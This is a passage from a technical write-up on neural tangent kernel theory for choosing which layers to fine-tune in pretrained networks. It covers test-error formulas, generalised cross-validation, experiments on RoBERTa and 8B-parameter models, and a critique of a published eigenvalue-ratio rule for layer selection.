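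For a fixed σ, adding a layer cannot reduce the variance, because it cannot reduce any eigenvalue. The bias may or may not drop by enough to offset any increase in variance. A larger ridge reduces the variance. With the best σ for each kernel, the total errors for the signal (1, 1) are about 0.228 for the base, 0.224 with S_1 and 0.309 with S_2. Changing the ridge alone moves S_1 from slightly worse than the base to slightly better.

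In fine-tuning, early stopping usually regularises the model in place of the ridge. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, bound the error of a fine-tuned transformer by a bias term, a variance term and a third term for the change in the kernel during training. Comparing trainable sets after the same number of steps is like comparing them at the same σ, and a layer may do badly because of error that a different stopping point would have removed.

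### Error on new reviews

A fixed-design calculation covers only the n training reviews. To calculate the error on new reviews, we have to treat the kernel as a function of any two reviews rather than as an n-by-n matrix. This function has eigenfunctions φ_i, which are patterns of outputs over all possible reviews, with eigenvalues Λ_i. The leading eigenvalues of the matrix are roughly nΛ_i. The target is a weighted sum of these eigenfunctions, with coefficients c_i.

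Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived the expected test error for any kernel using methods from statistical physics. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, reached an equivalent and simpler form. It starts from a number κ, an effective ridge, which solves

n = Σ_i Λ_i/(Λ_i + κ) + σ/κ

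The share of direction i that the fit learns, on average over training sets, is

L_i = Λ_i/(Λ_i + κ)

and the expected squared error on a new example, including the noise in its own label, is

test error = n/(n − Σ_i L_i²) × (Σ_i (1 − L_i)² c_i² + ν)

The learned share has the same form as the earlier fraction λ/(λ + σ), with κ in place of σ. But if the kernel has more than n nonzero eigenvalues, κ stays above zero even without a ridge, because n examples can determine at most n directions. The factor in front is at least 1 and measures how strongly the fit turns noise into error on new examples.

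The equation for κ implies that the learned shares add up to exactly n when there is no ridge, and to less than n when the ridge is positive. Simon and colleagues prove the no-ridge case as a conservation law that holds for every training set, not only on average. They also prove that raising one eigenvalue while the others stay fixed can only increase the learned share of its own direction and reduce the shares of the rest. This is probably the most important result in the theory for choosing layers, because a newly unfrozen layer makes some directions easier to learn at the expense of others.

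Suppose a kernel has 5 eigenvalues of 1 and 20 of 0.01, and is fitted to ten training examples with no ridge. The equations give κ ≈ 0.029, so the fit learns 97% of each strong direction and 26% of each weak one. If the target lies entirely in the strong directions, has a total squared size of 1 and carries no noise, the test error is about 0.002. Adding a layer that raises the 20 weak eigenvalues to 0.05 and leaves the strong ones unchanged increases κ to about 0.13. The learned share of each strong direction then drops to 89%, and the test error rises to 0.029, more than fourteen times as much, even though both kernels fit the training labels perfectly.

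With a noise variance of 0.25, however, the same added layer lowers the test error from 0.63 to 0.58. Adding the layer spreads the noise over more directions, each only partly learned, so the factor in front falls from 2.5 to 2.2. Simon and colleagues describe the opposite case, where the eigenvalues drop sharply after about the n-th, as overconfidence that the target lies in the leading n directions.

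In these formulas, freezing too many layers can also increase test error. If no trainable layer can produce a direction, that direction's eigenvalue and learned share are both zero, and any part of the target along it enters the formula exactly as noise does. Canatar and colleagues show that this part of the target can make test error rise for a while as training examples are added.

They call the match between labels and kernel task-model alignment, and measure it by the share of the target's squared size in the leading eigenfunctions. If two noise-free targets have the same kernel and data, and one has a larger share in the first k eigenfunctions for every k, that target has the lower relative test error at every training-set size. They compared two handwritten-digit tasks, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for both, but the error fell much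 faster for 0 and 1, whose labels lay mostly on the leading eigenfunctions. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) gives a rougher rule, which approximates the test error by the part of the target that lies beyond the first n directions. This rule accounts for alignment but not competition, and gives zero test error for both kernels in the 25-direction example.

These formulas rest on approximations. Simon and colleagues replace the kernel's features with random Gaussian ones that have the same averages and correlations, a step in their derivation that they call nonrigorous. The formulas still closely matched experiments on synthetic data and small images.

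### Tests on the kernels of pretrained networks

The theory has one practical difficulty, which is that nobody knows the eigenfunctions or the target coefficients for a real task. There is a way round it. In the same theory, the mean training error equals the test error multiplied by (σ/(nκ))², and σ/(nκ) is close to the average of σ/(λ_i + σ) over the training kernel's eigenvalues. Dividing therefore gives an estimate of test error that needs only the training examples:

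estimated test error = mean training error ÷ (average of σ/(λ_i + σ))²

This is generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s. The divisor penalises kernels that could have fitted any labels. In the two-review example with labels (1, 1), the base kernel and K + S_2 have the same training error, but the estimate is 0.009 for the base kernel and 0.205 for K + S_2. The estimate ranks S_1 first for those labels and S_2 first for (1, −1), although two examples are far too few for the values to mean much.

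Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested the estimate on tangent kernels of ResNets, a family of image networks, most of them pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. For each network and dataset they varied the number of training images and the ridge, and compared three predictions with the real test error. One was generalised cross-validation. Another used only the eigenvalues, with two free constants that they fitted to the observed errors. The last was the size of the fitted weight change divided by the square root of n, a quantity common in theoretical bounds. The correlations with test error were:

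| Dataset and network | Cross-validation estimate | Eigenvalues only | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

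The eigenvalue-only prediction did worse everywhere, even though it was fitted to the answers, and the correlation for the size of the weight change had the wrong sign. However, each correlation is for a single kernel. The table therefore shows that the estimate tracks test error as the data and ridge change, but a further experiment is needed to show whether it ranks sets of layers.

Wei and colleagues report one comparison between trainable sets. On CIFAR-100, regression on the last layer's activations, which amounts to linear probing, had a test error of 33.9%. Regression with the tangent kernel of all layers had 19.0%, and ordinary fine-tuning had 15.9%. The order was the same on the other three datasets, with a smaller gap on Flowers-102 (9.7%, 7.0% and 5.6%). So in these networks, including the extra directions from the earlier layers lowered test error despite the added variance, even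 with the kernel held fixed.

They also examined why pretraining helps. The pretrained kernel's eigenvalues fell off more slowly than those of a random network's kernel, which on its own should make generalisation worse. But the labels were much better aligned with the pretrained kernel's leading eigenvectors, and this more than compensated for the slower decay. On CIFAR-100, test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.124) for the pretrained kernel and n^(−0.014) for the random one, where n is the number of images. Ten times as many images would thus cut the error by about 25% with the pretrained kernel and 3% with the random one.

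*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) provides similar evidence from materials science, using a network that predicts a temperature for each material. On one measure, kernel regression had an error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained network's kernel and 21.7 kelvin with the kernel at random initial weights. The trained network itself had an error of 2.11 kelvin. Both kernels come from the same architecture, so the useful alignment came from training.

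For language models, the nearest evidence comes from Sun and Raskutti. They computed the kernel of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on 100 examples from each of six tasks and measured how fast the eigenvalues fell. Tasks with faster decay had better results from few examples, and this ordering held across all three regression tasks and across all three classification tasks. However, their theory predicts only a small effect. The predicted exponents of n differ by 0.05 between the classification tasks with the fastest and slowest decay, which changes the error by about 16% over a twentyfold increase in data. Accuracy on Amazon reviews came close to its best with fewer than 500 examples, while accuracy on the textual inference task RTE improved slowly throughout. Differences in alignment, which the eigenvalues don't measure, probably account for much of that gap. Like the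 condition numbers on RoBERTa, these results compare tasks, not layers.

Liu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that training error has very little power to predict test error. Any kernel with no zero eigenvalues can fit any labels arbitrarily closely if the ridge is small enough, so low training error is easy to achieve. Their experiments placed the target along one eigenvector at a time, and the test error rose steadily as they moved to later eigenvectors, which fits the theory above. Their conclusion applies to the uncorrected training error. Generalised cross-validation also starts from the training error, but it works by correcting that error for how easily the kernel fits any labels.

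They also found that the ridge helped only slightly, and only for targets on the weakest eigenvectors. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) calls a well-chosen ridge essential. The difference may be due to noise, which also makes a ridge valuable in the two-review example.

### Scores that combine the kernel with the labels

Two short formulas take the labels into account without a full estimate of test error. Deshpande and colleagues discussed both in 2021 while looking for a way to choose among pretrained image models. They based their selection scores on the first, rᵀKr, which is the speed of the first training step, and used the labels y in place of r. They did not use the second, rᵀK⁻¹r, for selection. It equals Σ_i (u_i · r)²/λ_i, so it is small when the labels have little component along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. It is also the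 squared size of the smallest weight change that fits the labels exactly in the linearised model.

A low rᵀK⁻¹r guarantees a high rᵀKr, because their product is at least ‖r‖⁴. The reverse does not hold, and with mixed labels the scores can disagree. For residual labels of (1, 0), half of the squared length lies on each pattern:

| Kernel | rᵀKr (higher is better) | rᵀK⁻¹r (lower is better) | Expected error with noise variance 0.25 |
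|---|---|---|---|
| K | 2.05 | 5.13 | 0.426 |
| K + S_1 | 4.05 | 5.06 | 0.431 |
| K + S_2 | 2.55 | 0.58 | 0.452 |

The speed score ranks S_1 first, because doubling a large eigenvalue adds more to the score than raising a small one. The inverse score ranks S_2 first. At σ = 0.1 and with a true signal of (1, 0), the base kernel with no layer added has the lowest expected error. If each kernel gets its own best ridge, S_2 has the lowest error, at about 0.36, compared with about 0.41 for both the base kernel and S_1.

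The speed score reliably measures the first steps of plain gradient descent. It needs normalising to be a guide to test error, because a layer with large gradients raises it whether or not those gradients suit the task. Deshpande and colleagues centre the kernel and the table of label agreements and divide by their sizes, much as Lou and colleagues do for their alignment measure. Even without centring, dividing by size changes the ranking above. S_2 comes first with 0.61, and the other two kernels tie at 0.51.

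A theorem supports the inverse score. In 2019, Arora and colleagues proved that test error is at most of the order of √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) for a two-layer network with a wide enough hidden layer, trained for a long time on labels without noise (conditions as given in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, 2024). A fine-tuned transformer meets few of these conditions. Deshpande and colleagues accept that the bound may be vacuous for real networks and use the formula only as an empirical score.

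Near-zero eigenvalues make the score fragile. The weakest eigenvalue in the RoBERTa-base kernels is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. On an eigenvector that weak, a squared label component of 0.01, which could easily be noise, would add more than three million to the score. Adding the ridge to K prevents this. Without a ridge, the size of the weight change is the square root of the score, and Wei and colleagues found that it grew with the number of images while the test error fell. The score therefore cannot be used to compare training sets of different sizes. Their results don't show whether it can rank layers on one fixed, clean sample, where it has the best chance of working.

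### Requirements for a layer criterion

Without normalisation, neither score can justify freezing a layer. This matters more when choosing layers than when choosing whole models. Adding a layer kernel to K never lowers rᵀKr or raises rᵀK⁻¹r, so both scores always rate full fine-tuning at least as highly as any smaller trainable set. They can rank sets only after something else, such as a memory budget, has fixed how many layers will train.

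A criterion for finding the set of layers with the lowest test error must be able to get worse when a layer is added. It must use the labels, allow for noise and for the directions that the new layer strengthens needlessly, and use a ridge or stopping time chosen separately for each set. Generalised cross-validation does all of this. Jacot and colleagues named it the kernel alignment risk estimator in 2020, and Schwab and colleagues trained tangent kernels directly to minimise it. On simulated data, handwritten digits and a particle-physics dataset, the resulting kernels had lower test error than the ordinary trained network. This is good evidence that the estimate remains useful when a kernel is trained to minimise it, though Schwab and colleagues changed the network's weights and not the choice of layers.

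Applying the estimate to layers would take little computation. The kernel for a subset of layers is the sum of those layers' kernels, so after one pass over the sample, scoring all 4,096 subsets of a twelve-layer model takes only operations on small matrices. With 32 examples, however, the best of 4,096 estimates would partly reflect luck and would need to be confirmed on a larger sample or held-out data. The estimate also assumes that new examples resemble the training data, so it does not cover distribution shift.

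Every quantity in this section uses the kernel at the pretrained weights, but the kernel can change during training. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) tracked the alignment between kernel and labels while BERT-small, a small language model, learned to classify film reviews, and found that it rose. A layer that scores poorly at the start may therefore become better suited to the task as the kernel changes.

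## When fine-tuning follows its tangent kernel

The kernel at the pretrained weights predicts the outcome of fine-tuning only if two conditions hold. The outputs must change by about as much as the first-order estimate g(x) · (θ − θ_0), and the gradients g(x) must stay close to their starting values, so that the kernel barely changes. Malladi and colleagues call the first condition linearisation and the second fixed features, and they say that training that meets both shows "kernel behaviour".

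A network with two weights shows how the conditions fail. Let the output be w_2 w_1 x, with x = 1 and both weights starting at 1. The gradient is (w_2, w_1), so the kernel value is w_1² + w_2², which starts at 2. If training raises both weights by 0.1, the output becomes 1.21 and the linearised model gives 1.20, but the kernel grows by 21%, to 2.42. If both weights rise by 1, the output is 4, the linearised model gives 3 and the kernel value is 8. The kernel therefore changes substantially well before the linearised model becomes inaccurate. If w_2 is frozen, the output is exactly linear in w_1 and the kernel never changes.

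### The 2022 experiments on RoBERTa

Malladi and colleagues ran the best-known test of kernel behaviour in language models in 2022, on RoBERTa-base. Pretraining taught RoBERTa to fill in hidden words, and they used this ability in place of a new head. They added a prompt such as "It was ___" to each review and compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. They fine-tuned the model on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class and five random draws of the examples, and compared the results with those of a classifier built from the starting kernel. With plain gradient descent, the accuracies on seven of the tasks were:

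| Task | Fine-tuning, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuning, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film sentiment) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR (film sentiment) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 62.1 | 60.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| MNLI (textual inference) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
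| SNLI (textual inference) | 65.7 | 57.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC (question types) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned score on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour. However, the thresholds for kernel behaviour were generous. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could differ from their starting values by an average relative distance of up to 2, where doubling every entry counts as 1. On the three inference tasks in the table, the kernel fell further behind fine-tuning with more examples, perhaps because fitting them required larger changes to the network.

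Malladi and colleagues also tested the kernel without a prompt, using a new head that they had first trained by linear probing. The kernel then trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was only 3 points. Their theory may explain the difference. They prove that a very wide network shows kernel behaviour if the prompt turns the task into a case of what the network learned in pretraining, because the initial errors are then small and the weights need to change very little. A random head starts with large errors, however wide the network is.

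They blame unsuitable prompts for the failures. For TREC, the prompt was just a colon, and for MNLI and SNLI, the word "Maybe" made the sentences ungrammatical. They offered these explanations after the results were in. The inference tasks also don't fit the theory well, because the pretrained model was already much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed, and close to chance on RTE, where it succeeded.

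Training settings matter too. On AG News, the kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have been enough, but that tuning for the best accuracy led to a larger one, which took the network out of the kernel regime.

Adam also needs a different kernel. Early in training, its steps depend mostly on the sign of each gradient entry, so Malladi and colleagues replaced g(x′) with its signs. A simpler version also replaces g(x) with its signs, which makes each diagonal entry of a layer kernel the number of weights in the layer with a nonzero gradient. The trace of this simpler kernel therefore doesn't reflect the large differences between layers in activation and signal strength. The sign kernels usually did about as well as the ordinary one, but they describe only early training.

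### Larger models

More recent tests have used models about sixty times the size of RoBERTa-base. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, computed an approximate tangent kernel for Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning and after each of ten passes through the data. They compared each later kernel with the initial one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. On financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, the similarity after ten passes of LoRA fine-tuning was above 0.99 in seven of eight cases and 0.979 in the other, Qwen3-8B on medical questions.

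They also compared methods on the financial task. IA3 is a method that trains only a small set of scaling factors.

| Model | LoRA, after 10 passes | IA3, after 10 passes | Full fine-tuning, after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.9991 | 0.9988 | 0.9961 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9975 | 1.0000 | 0.9853 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
| Hermes3-8B | 0.9915 | 0.9992 | 0.9883 |

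Full fine-tuning changed the kernel most in all four models, but only slightly. These figures are good evidence that the dominant part of the kernel is stable, but we can learn little from them about the weak directions. In the earlier two-review example, raising the opposed pattern's eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.5 still leaves a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the old and new kernels. Cosine similarity is also unaffected by changes in the kernel's overall size.

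Wang and colleagues prove that training with a kernel nearly collinear with the starting kernel matches training with the starting kernel on an adjusted time scale, apart from an error term. At a similarity of 0.99, the error can be as large as 14% of the product of the starting kernel's norm and the size of the loss gradient. In the two-review example, 14% of the norm is about 0.57, more than five times the weak eigenvalue, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the opposed pattern.

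A few eigenvalues often dominate the kernel. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, studied kernels for individual word positions in three models, including RoBERTa-base and LLaMA-3-8B, and found that the trace was only 1.5 to 5.2 times the largest eigenvalue. They also report that the weights of LLaMA-3-8B moved by less than 0.011 on average in every parameter group, and take this as support for the kernel view. But small movements in billions of weights can add up, and an average does not show how much the gradients changed. Kowsher and Chen treat the kernel analysis as a guide to design rather than an exact description of training.

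In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a language model is rewarded for each correct answer. They found that the linearised model often approximated the trained model well, and that internal features changed very little. They see this as a limitation. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, they pretrained networks on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then used reinforcement learning on a training set made up mostly of the rare classes. When the pretraining data was more uneven, the starting kernel aligned less with the labels in this second set, and the networks took longer to learn the rare classes. So a network that stays near its kernel is easier to predict, but it may do poorly on a task whose labels align poorly with that kernel.

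### A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues add a penalty to keep fine-tuning near the pretrained weights θ_0. They minimise the sum of squared errors plus (μ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖², where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the error and then back towards θ_0 by a fraction ημ of their distance from it, where η is the learning rate.

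They skip the pull toward θ_0 at any step where the inner product of the error's gradient with θ − θ_0 is negative, because moving back would then increase the error. They state in Theorem 1 that the training error never rises under this rule if the steps are very small.

Theorem 2 bounds how far the weights can move. Let L be the largest rate at which the vector of training outputs can change per unit of weight movement, and let r be the residual labels as before. With a constant pull, after time t,

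‖θ_t − θ_0‖ ≤ 2L‖r‖ (1 − e^(−μt))/μ

The error's gradient can push the weights away from their starting point at a rate of at most 2L‖r‖, while the pull brings them back at a rate of μ times their distance from it. The distance therefore never exceeds 2L‖r‖/μ. Without the pull, the bound is 2L‖r‖t, which grows with training time t.

For the gap between the network and its linearised model, let M be the largest rate at which the gradients change as the weights move. Theorem 3 says that the gap, measured over the training outputs, is at most

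b (t − (1 − e^(−μt))/μ), where b = 2L²‖r‖ (4M‖r‖/μ + 1)

The term with M reflects the change in the kernel. The +1 arises because the proof compares a penalised network with a linearised model that has no penalty, so the bound grows with time even for an exactly linear network, where M is zero. As μ increases, the bound approaches 2L²‖r‖t instead of zero, because a very strong penalty holds the network still while the linearised model continues to learn. If both had the same penalty, a similar proof would give a gap of at most 10L²M‖r‖²/μ² at all times, which vanishes when M is zero.

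The bounds L and M need to hold only within some radius R of the pretrained weights. Theorem 4 gives the pull strength that keeps the weights within that radius indefinitely, μ_0 = 2L‖r‖/R. With a weaker pull μ, the guarantee holds only until time (1/μ) ln(1/(1 − μ/μ_0)). Rahimi Afzal and colleagues estimate a Lipschitz constant for RoBERTa-base by taking pairs of inputs and dividing the difference in output by the distance between the inputs. This measures sensitivity to the input text, whereas L measures sensitivity to the weights, so it does not give a value for μ_0.

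The selective rule also fits awkwardly with the theorems, because Theorems 3 and 4 assume that the pull is always on. In the linearised model, with very small steps and no pull so far, the inner product that controls the rule is

−2 Σ_i e^(−2λ_i t) (1 − e^(−2λ_i t)) (u_i · r)²

This is never positive. Each pattern moves steadily from the pretrained output towards the label without overshooting, so a step back would increase the error. If the test covers all trainable weights at once, the pull never switches on after the start. Larger steps, random batches of examples or a separate test for each group of weights can switch it on. The bounds do hold for an ordinary constant penalty, because with very small steps the sum of error and penalty never rises above the initial error.

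The guarantee covers squared error, gradient descent and penalised training. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say explicitly that it does not extend to fine-tuning without the penalty. For their experiments they used LoRA on RoBERTa-base with cross-entropy and AdamW, a variant of Adam, and measured the result at a single point in training:

| Pull strength μ | CoLA: distance | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
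|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.822 | 1.28 | 80.15 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.15 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 1.27 | 80.24 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 1.25 | 79.38 | 0.424 | 2.957 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 0.404 | 1.39 | 80.44 | 0.369 | 2.635 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3 |

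The distance shrinks with each increase in μ, but the gap sometimes grows. On CoLA, the gap rises from 1.25 to 1.39 when μ goes from 2 to 5. On SST-2, a weak pull of μ = 0.1 raises the gap from 2.791 to 3.397, and it stays above its unpenalised value until μ reaches 5. The strongest pull gives the smallest gap on both tasks, but compared with no pull it lowers accuracy by about five points on CoLA and more than two on SST-2.

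The remaining gap may also be large in practice. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured how far the network's predicted probabilities were from those of its linearised model, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. On SST-2 it was 0.54 without the penalty and 0.52 with μ = 2. For a single review, a divergence of about 0.5 could mean that one model is 95% sure the review is favourable and the other is undecided. If the reported figures are averages per review, the network was still far from its linearised model at the settings with the best accuracy. The penalty clearly keeps the weights close, but these results are weaker evidence that it makes the kernel accurate.

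### Width and early stopping

Sun and Raskutti prove a guarantee for pretrained transformers that relies on a very wide network and early stopping instead of a penalty. They show that the kernel's change during training is at most of the order of 1/√d, where d is the width. The error of the linearised model shrinks at about the same rate. With the best stopping time, the squared error on new data falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

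Their stopping rule uses the eigenvalues λ̂_i of K/n. It finds the smallest positive number ρ that satisfies

√((1/n) Σ_i min(λ̂_i, ρ²)) ≤ C²ρ²/(2es)

where s measures the noise in the labels, C is the size of the required change in the function as measured by the kernel, and e is the usual constant 2.718. More noise gives a larger ρ, and so does a kernel whose eigenvalues fall slowly. A larger ρ calls for earlier stopping. An engineer knows neither s nor C, so in practice a held-out set decides when to stop.

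The proof makes the strong assumption that pretraining moves the weights at most a distance of order 1/√d from their random initialisation. Malladi and colleagues avoid this assumption but require the pretrained network to almost solve the new task already. Real language models may satisfy neither condition, so the measurements on trained models are the better guide.

### How the kernel moves

Training the head first changes part of the kernel before full fine-tuning starts. The layer kernels below the head grow with the square of the head's weights, and Tomihari and Sato found that linear probing on RTE enlarged those weights much more than full fine-tuning or LoRA did. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as outputs grow on examples that the classifier already gets right, and linear probing can increase those outputs only by changing the head.

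Suppose the head contributes half of the kernel's trace and the layers below it contribute the other half, and linear probing triples the head's weights without changing their direction. The lower layers' kernels become nine times as large, and the head's share falls from 50% to 10%. In practice, linear probing also changes the direction of the head's weights, which can change how the lower layers compare with one another. A kernel computed with a random head may therefore rank layers differently from one computed after linear probing. If fine-tuning will start from the trained head, the kernel computed after linear probing is the relevant one.

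Training the head first also tends to preserve the pretrained features. It leaves less error for fine-tuning to correct, and it makes the head's weights larger. If the weights are three times as large, a given change in output needs only a third of the change in the features. Tomihari and Sato offer this as a reason why linear probing followed by fine-tuning distorts the features less than fine-tuning alone. The larger weights also make the model's stated confidence less accurate, but a simple rescaling of the outputs can correct this.

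During training, the kernel's eigenvectors can also rotate towards the labels. In the experiments of *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, larger learning rates produced more rotation. With a large enough learning rate η, the top eigenvalue rises to about 2/η, the limit of stability, and then oscillates around it. In a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 small images, alignment with the labels rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step on average while the network's sharpness (closely related to the top eigenvalue) was falling. When sharpness was rising, alignment either increased only slightly or fell.

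A two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. After a short time, its output on the training examples is approximately cv, where c is a number and v is a vector with one entry per example. Its kernel is c²XᵀX + vvᵀ, where X holds the inputs. As the output approaches the labels, v aligns with the label vector, so vvᵀ strengthens the pattern the network is learning. If c falls and v grows in proportion, the output stays the same, but the kernel shifts from the input similarities in XᵀX towards the labels.

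These experiments mostly trained small networks from scratch, so the rotation may be much weaker in fine-tuning. But the high cosine similarities in large models do not rule it out. In the two-review example, raising the weak eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the kernel's alignment with the labels (1, −1) about fivefold, from 0.025 to 0.124, yet the cosine similarity between the old and new kernels is 0.995.

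### Choices that make the kernel picture safer

The head alone is the safest trainable set because the linearised model is then exact. Freezing layers also helps in general, because it removes products of changes in different layers, such as the product of the two weight changes in w_2 w_1 x. But the layers still being trained may then have to move further. In the two-review example, fitting the labels (1, −1) exactly in the linearised model requires the weights to move a distance of at least 4.5 with the base kernel, but only 1.3 once the layer with kernel S_2 is added. A small trainable set is therefore safer only if its kernel covers the directions needed for the task.

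With LoRA, a higher rank brings the starting kernel closer to that of full fine-tuning, but does not by itself ensure that training follows that kernel. The update contains the product BA, so it is nonlinear when both matrices train. Freezing A would remove this source of nonlinearity. At low rank, the kernel should be computed from the adapters that will be trained, including their random A matrices.

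Low learning rates and short training both help keep fine-tuning close to its tangent kernel. Halving the rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the total training time t unchanged, so the weights move about as far, but training stays further from the edge of stability. On the financial task, Wang and colleagues found similarities of about 0.998 or higher for up to 50 passes at learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002, while training diverged at 0.02. Duration had a clearer effect on medical questions, where the similarity for Llama3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.9991 after one pass to 0.9938 after ten.

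A short trial run can test the kernel approximation. After a few hundred steps, an engineer can compare the network's outputs with f(x; θ_0) + g(x) · (θ − θ_0), which needs only one directional derivative per example and no stored gradients. Recomputing the layer kernels after the same steps shows whether they still favour the same layers. Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods but not sets of layers, so their results don't show whether a layer ranking from the starting kernel still holds after training.

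## Choosing layers by the eigenvalues they add

Computing a tangent kernel takes gradients from a few dozen examples, while fine-tuning may take thousands of steps. If the kernel's eigenvalues were enough to choose layers, an engineer could skip most trial training. At least two research groups have published rules for choosing layers this way. One rule is to train the layers that raise the kernel's largest eigenvalue least. The other is to train the layers whose own kernels have the largest top eigenvalues, so the two rules often lead to opposite choices.

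### The smallest-ratio rule

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues presented the first of these rules at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It grew out of a 2024 workshop paper by the same four researchers, *Can the Spectrum of the Neural Tangent Kernel Anticipate Fine-Tuning Performance?*, whose abstract reports a correlation between the spectrum and fine-tuning performance but does not mention choosing layers. The rule needs a base trainable set, such as an adapter on the first layer's key projection, and a list of candidate layers to add to it. It then has five steps:

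1. Draw a small sample of training examples (32 in the experiments).
2. Compute the kernel K of the base trainable set.
3. Compute the layer kernel S_l of each candidate.
4. For each subset C of the candidates, add up the layer kernels to get S_C, and compute the ratio ρ = (λ_1(K + S_C) + σ)/(λ_1(K) + σ).
5. Add the subset with the smallest ratio to the trainable set.

The denominator is the same for every subset, and the ridge σ adds the same amount to every numerator. The rule therefore picks the subset that gives the smallest top eigenvalue, whatever the value of σ. It does not use the labels.

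In the two-review example, S_1 raises the top eigenvalue from 4 to 8, and S_2 leaves it unchanged. With σ = 0.1 the ratios are 1.98 and 1, so the rule picks S_2, even when both reviews are favourable and S_1 would be the better choice.

Adding a layer can never lower the top eigenvalue, so the ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 when no layer is added. If the number of layers were not fixed in advance, the rule would therefore add none, or only one if it had to add something. The published pseudocode does not specify the number, so the engineer has to set it.

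Even among subsets of equal size, the rule favours layers with small gradients. A layer with no effect on the output has a kernel of zero and gets a perfect ratio of 1. Lowering the constant α of a candidate's LoRA adapter could also improve the candidate's ratio, because the adapter's kernel is proportional to α². This would slow the adapter's learning under plain gradient descent without making the layer any more suitable.

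The rule would make more sense if all the candidate kernels had the same trace. A small rise in the top eigenvalue would then mean that a candidate adds most of its strength where the base kernel is weak. If S_1 is scaled down to have the same trace as S_2, it raises the top eigenvalue to 5, while S_2 leaves it at 4. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not scale the kernels this way.

### Theorem 7 and Corollary 1

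The formal argument for the rule combines the bound on training error with the relative bound on eigenvalues. Theorem 7 of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues assumes that the base kernel's regularised condition number is at most c. It then bounds the training error after adding a layer, R_new, relative to the error before, R_old:

ρ/a ≤ √(R_new/R_old) ≤ aρ, where a = c/(1 − η)²

As before, η is the largest eigenvalue of K^(−1/2) S K^(−1/2). Corollary 1 compares two candidates with ratios ρ_1 and ρ_2 and training errors R_1 and R_2:

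(1/b)(ρ_1/ρ_2) ≤ √(R_1/R_2) ≤ b(ρ_1/ρ_2), where b = a_1a_2

Here a_1 and a_2 are the values of a for the two candidates. A few lines of algebra show that a small ratio does not guarantee a low training error, even though the upper limits grow with the ratio.

The proof divides by 1 − η, which is valid only if η < 1. The theorem omits this condition, and S_2 violates it with η = 10. With σ = 0.1, the base kernel has c = 20.5, so a = 20.5/81, or about 0.25. Since ρ = 1, the theorem's lower bound on the square root of the error ratio is 3.95 and its upper bound is 0.25, which is impossible. The true value lies between 0.17 and 1, depending on the labels. For S_1, η = 1, so a is infinite and the theorem gives no information. Many candidates will also violate the condition on real kernels, because the smallest eigenvalues of those kernels are so close to zero.

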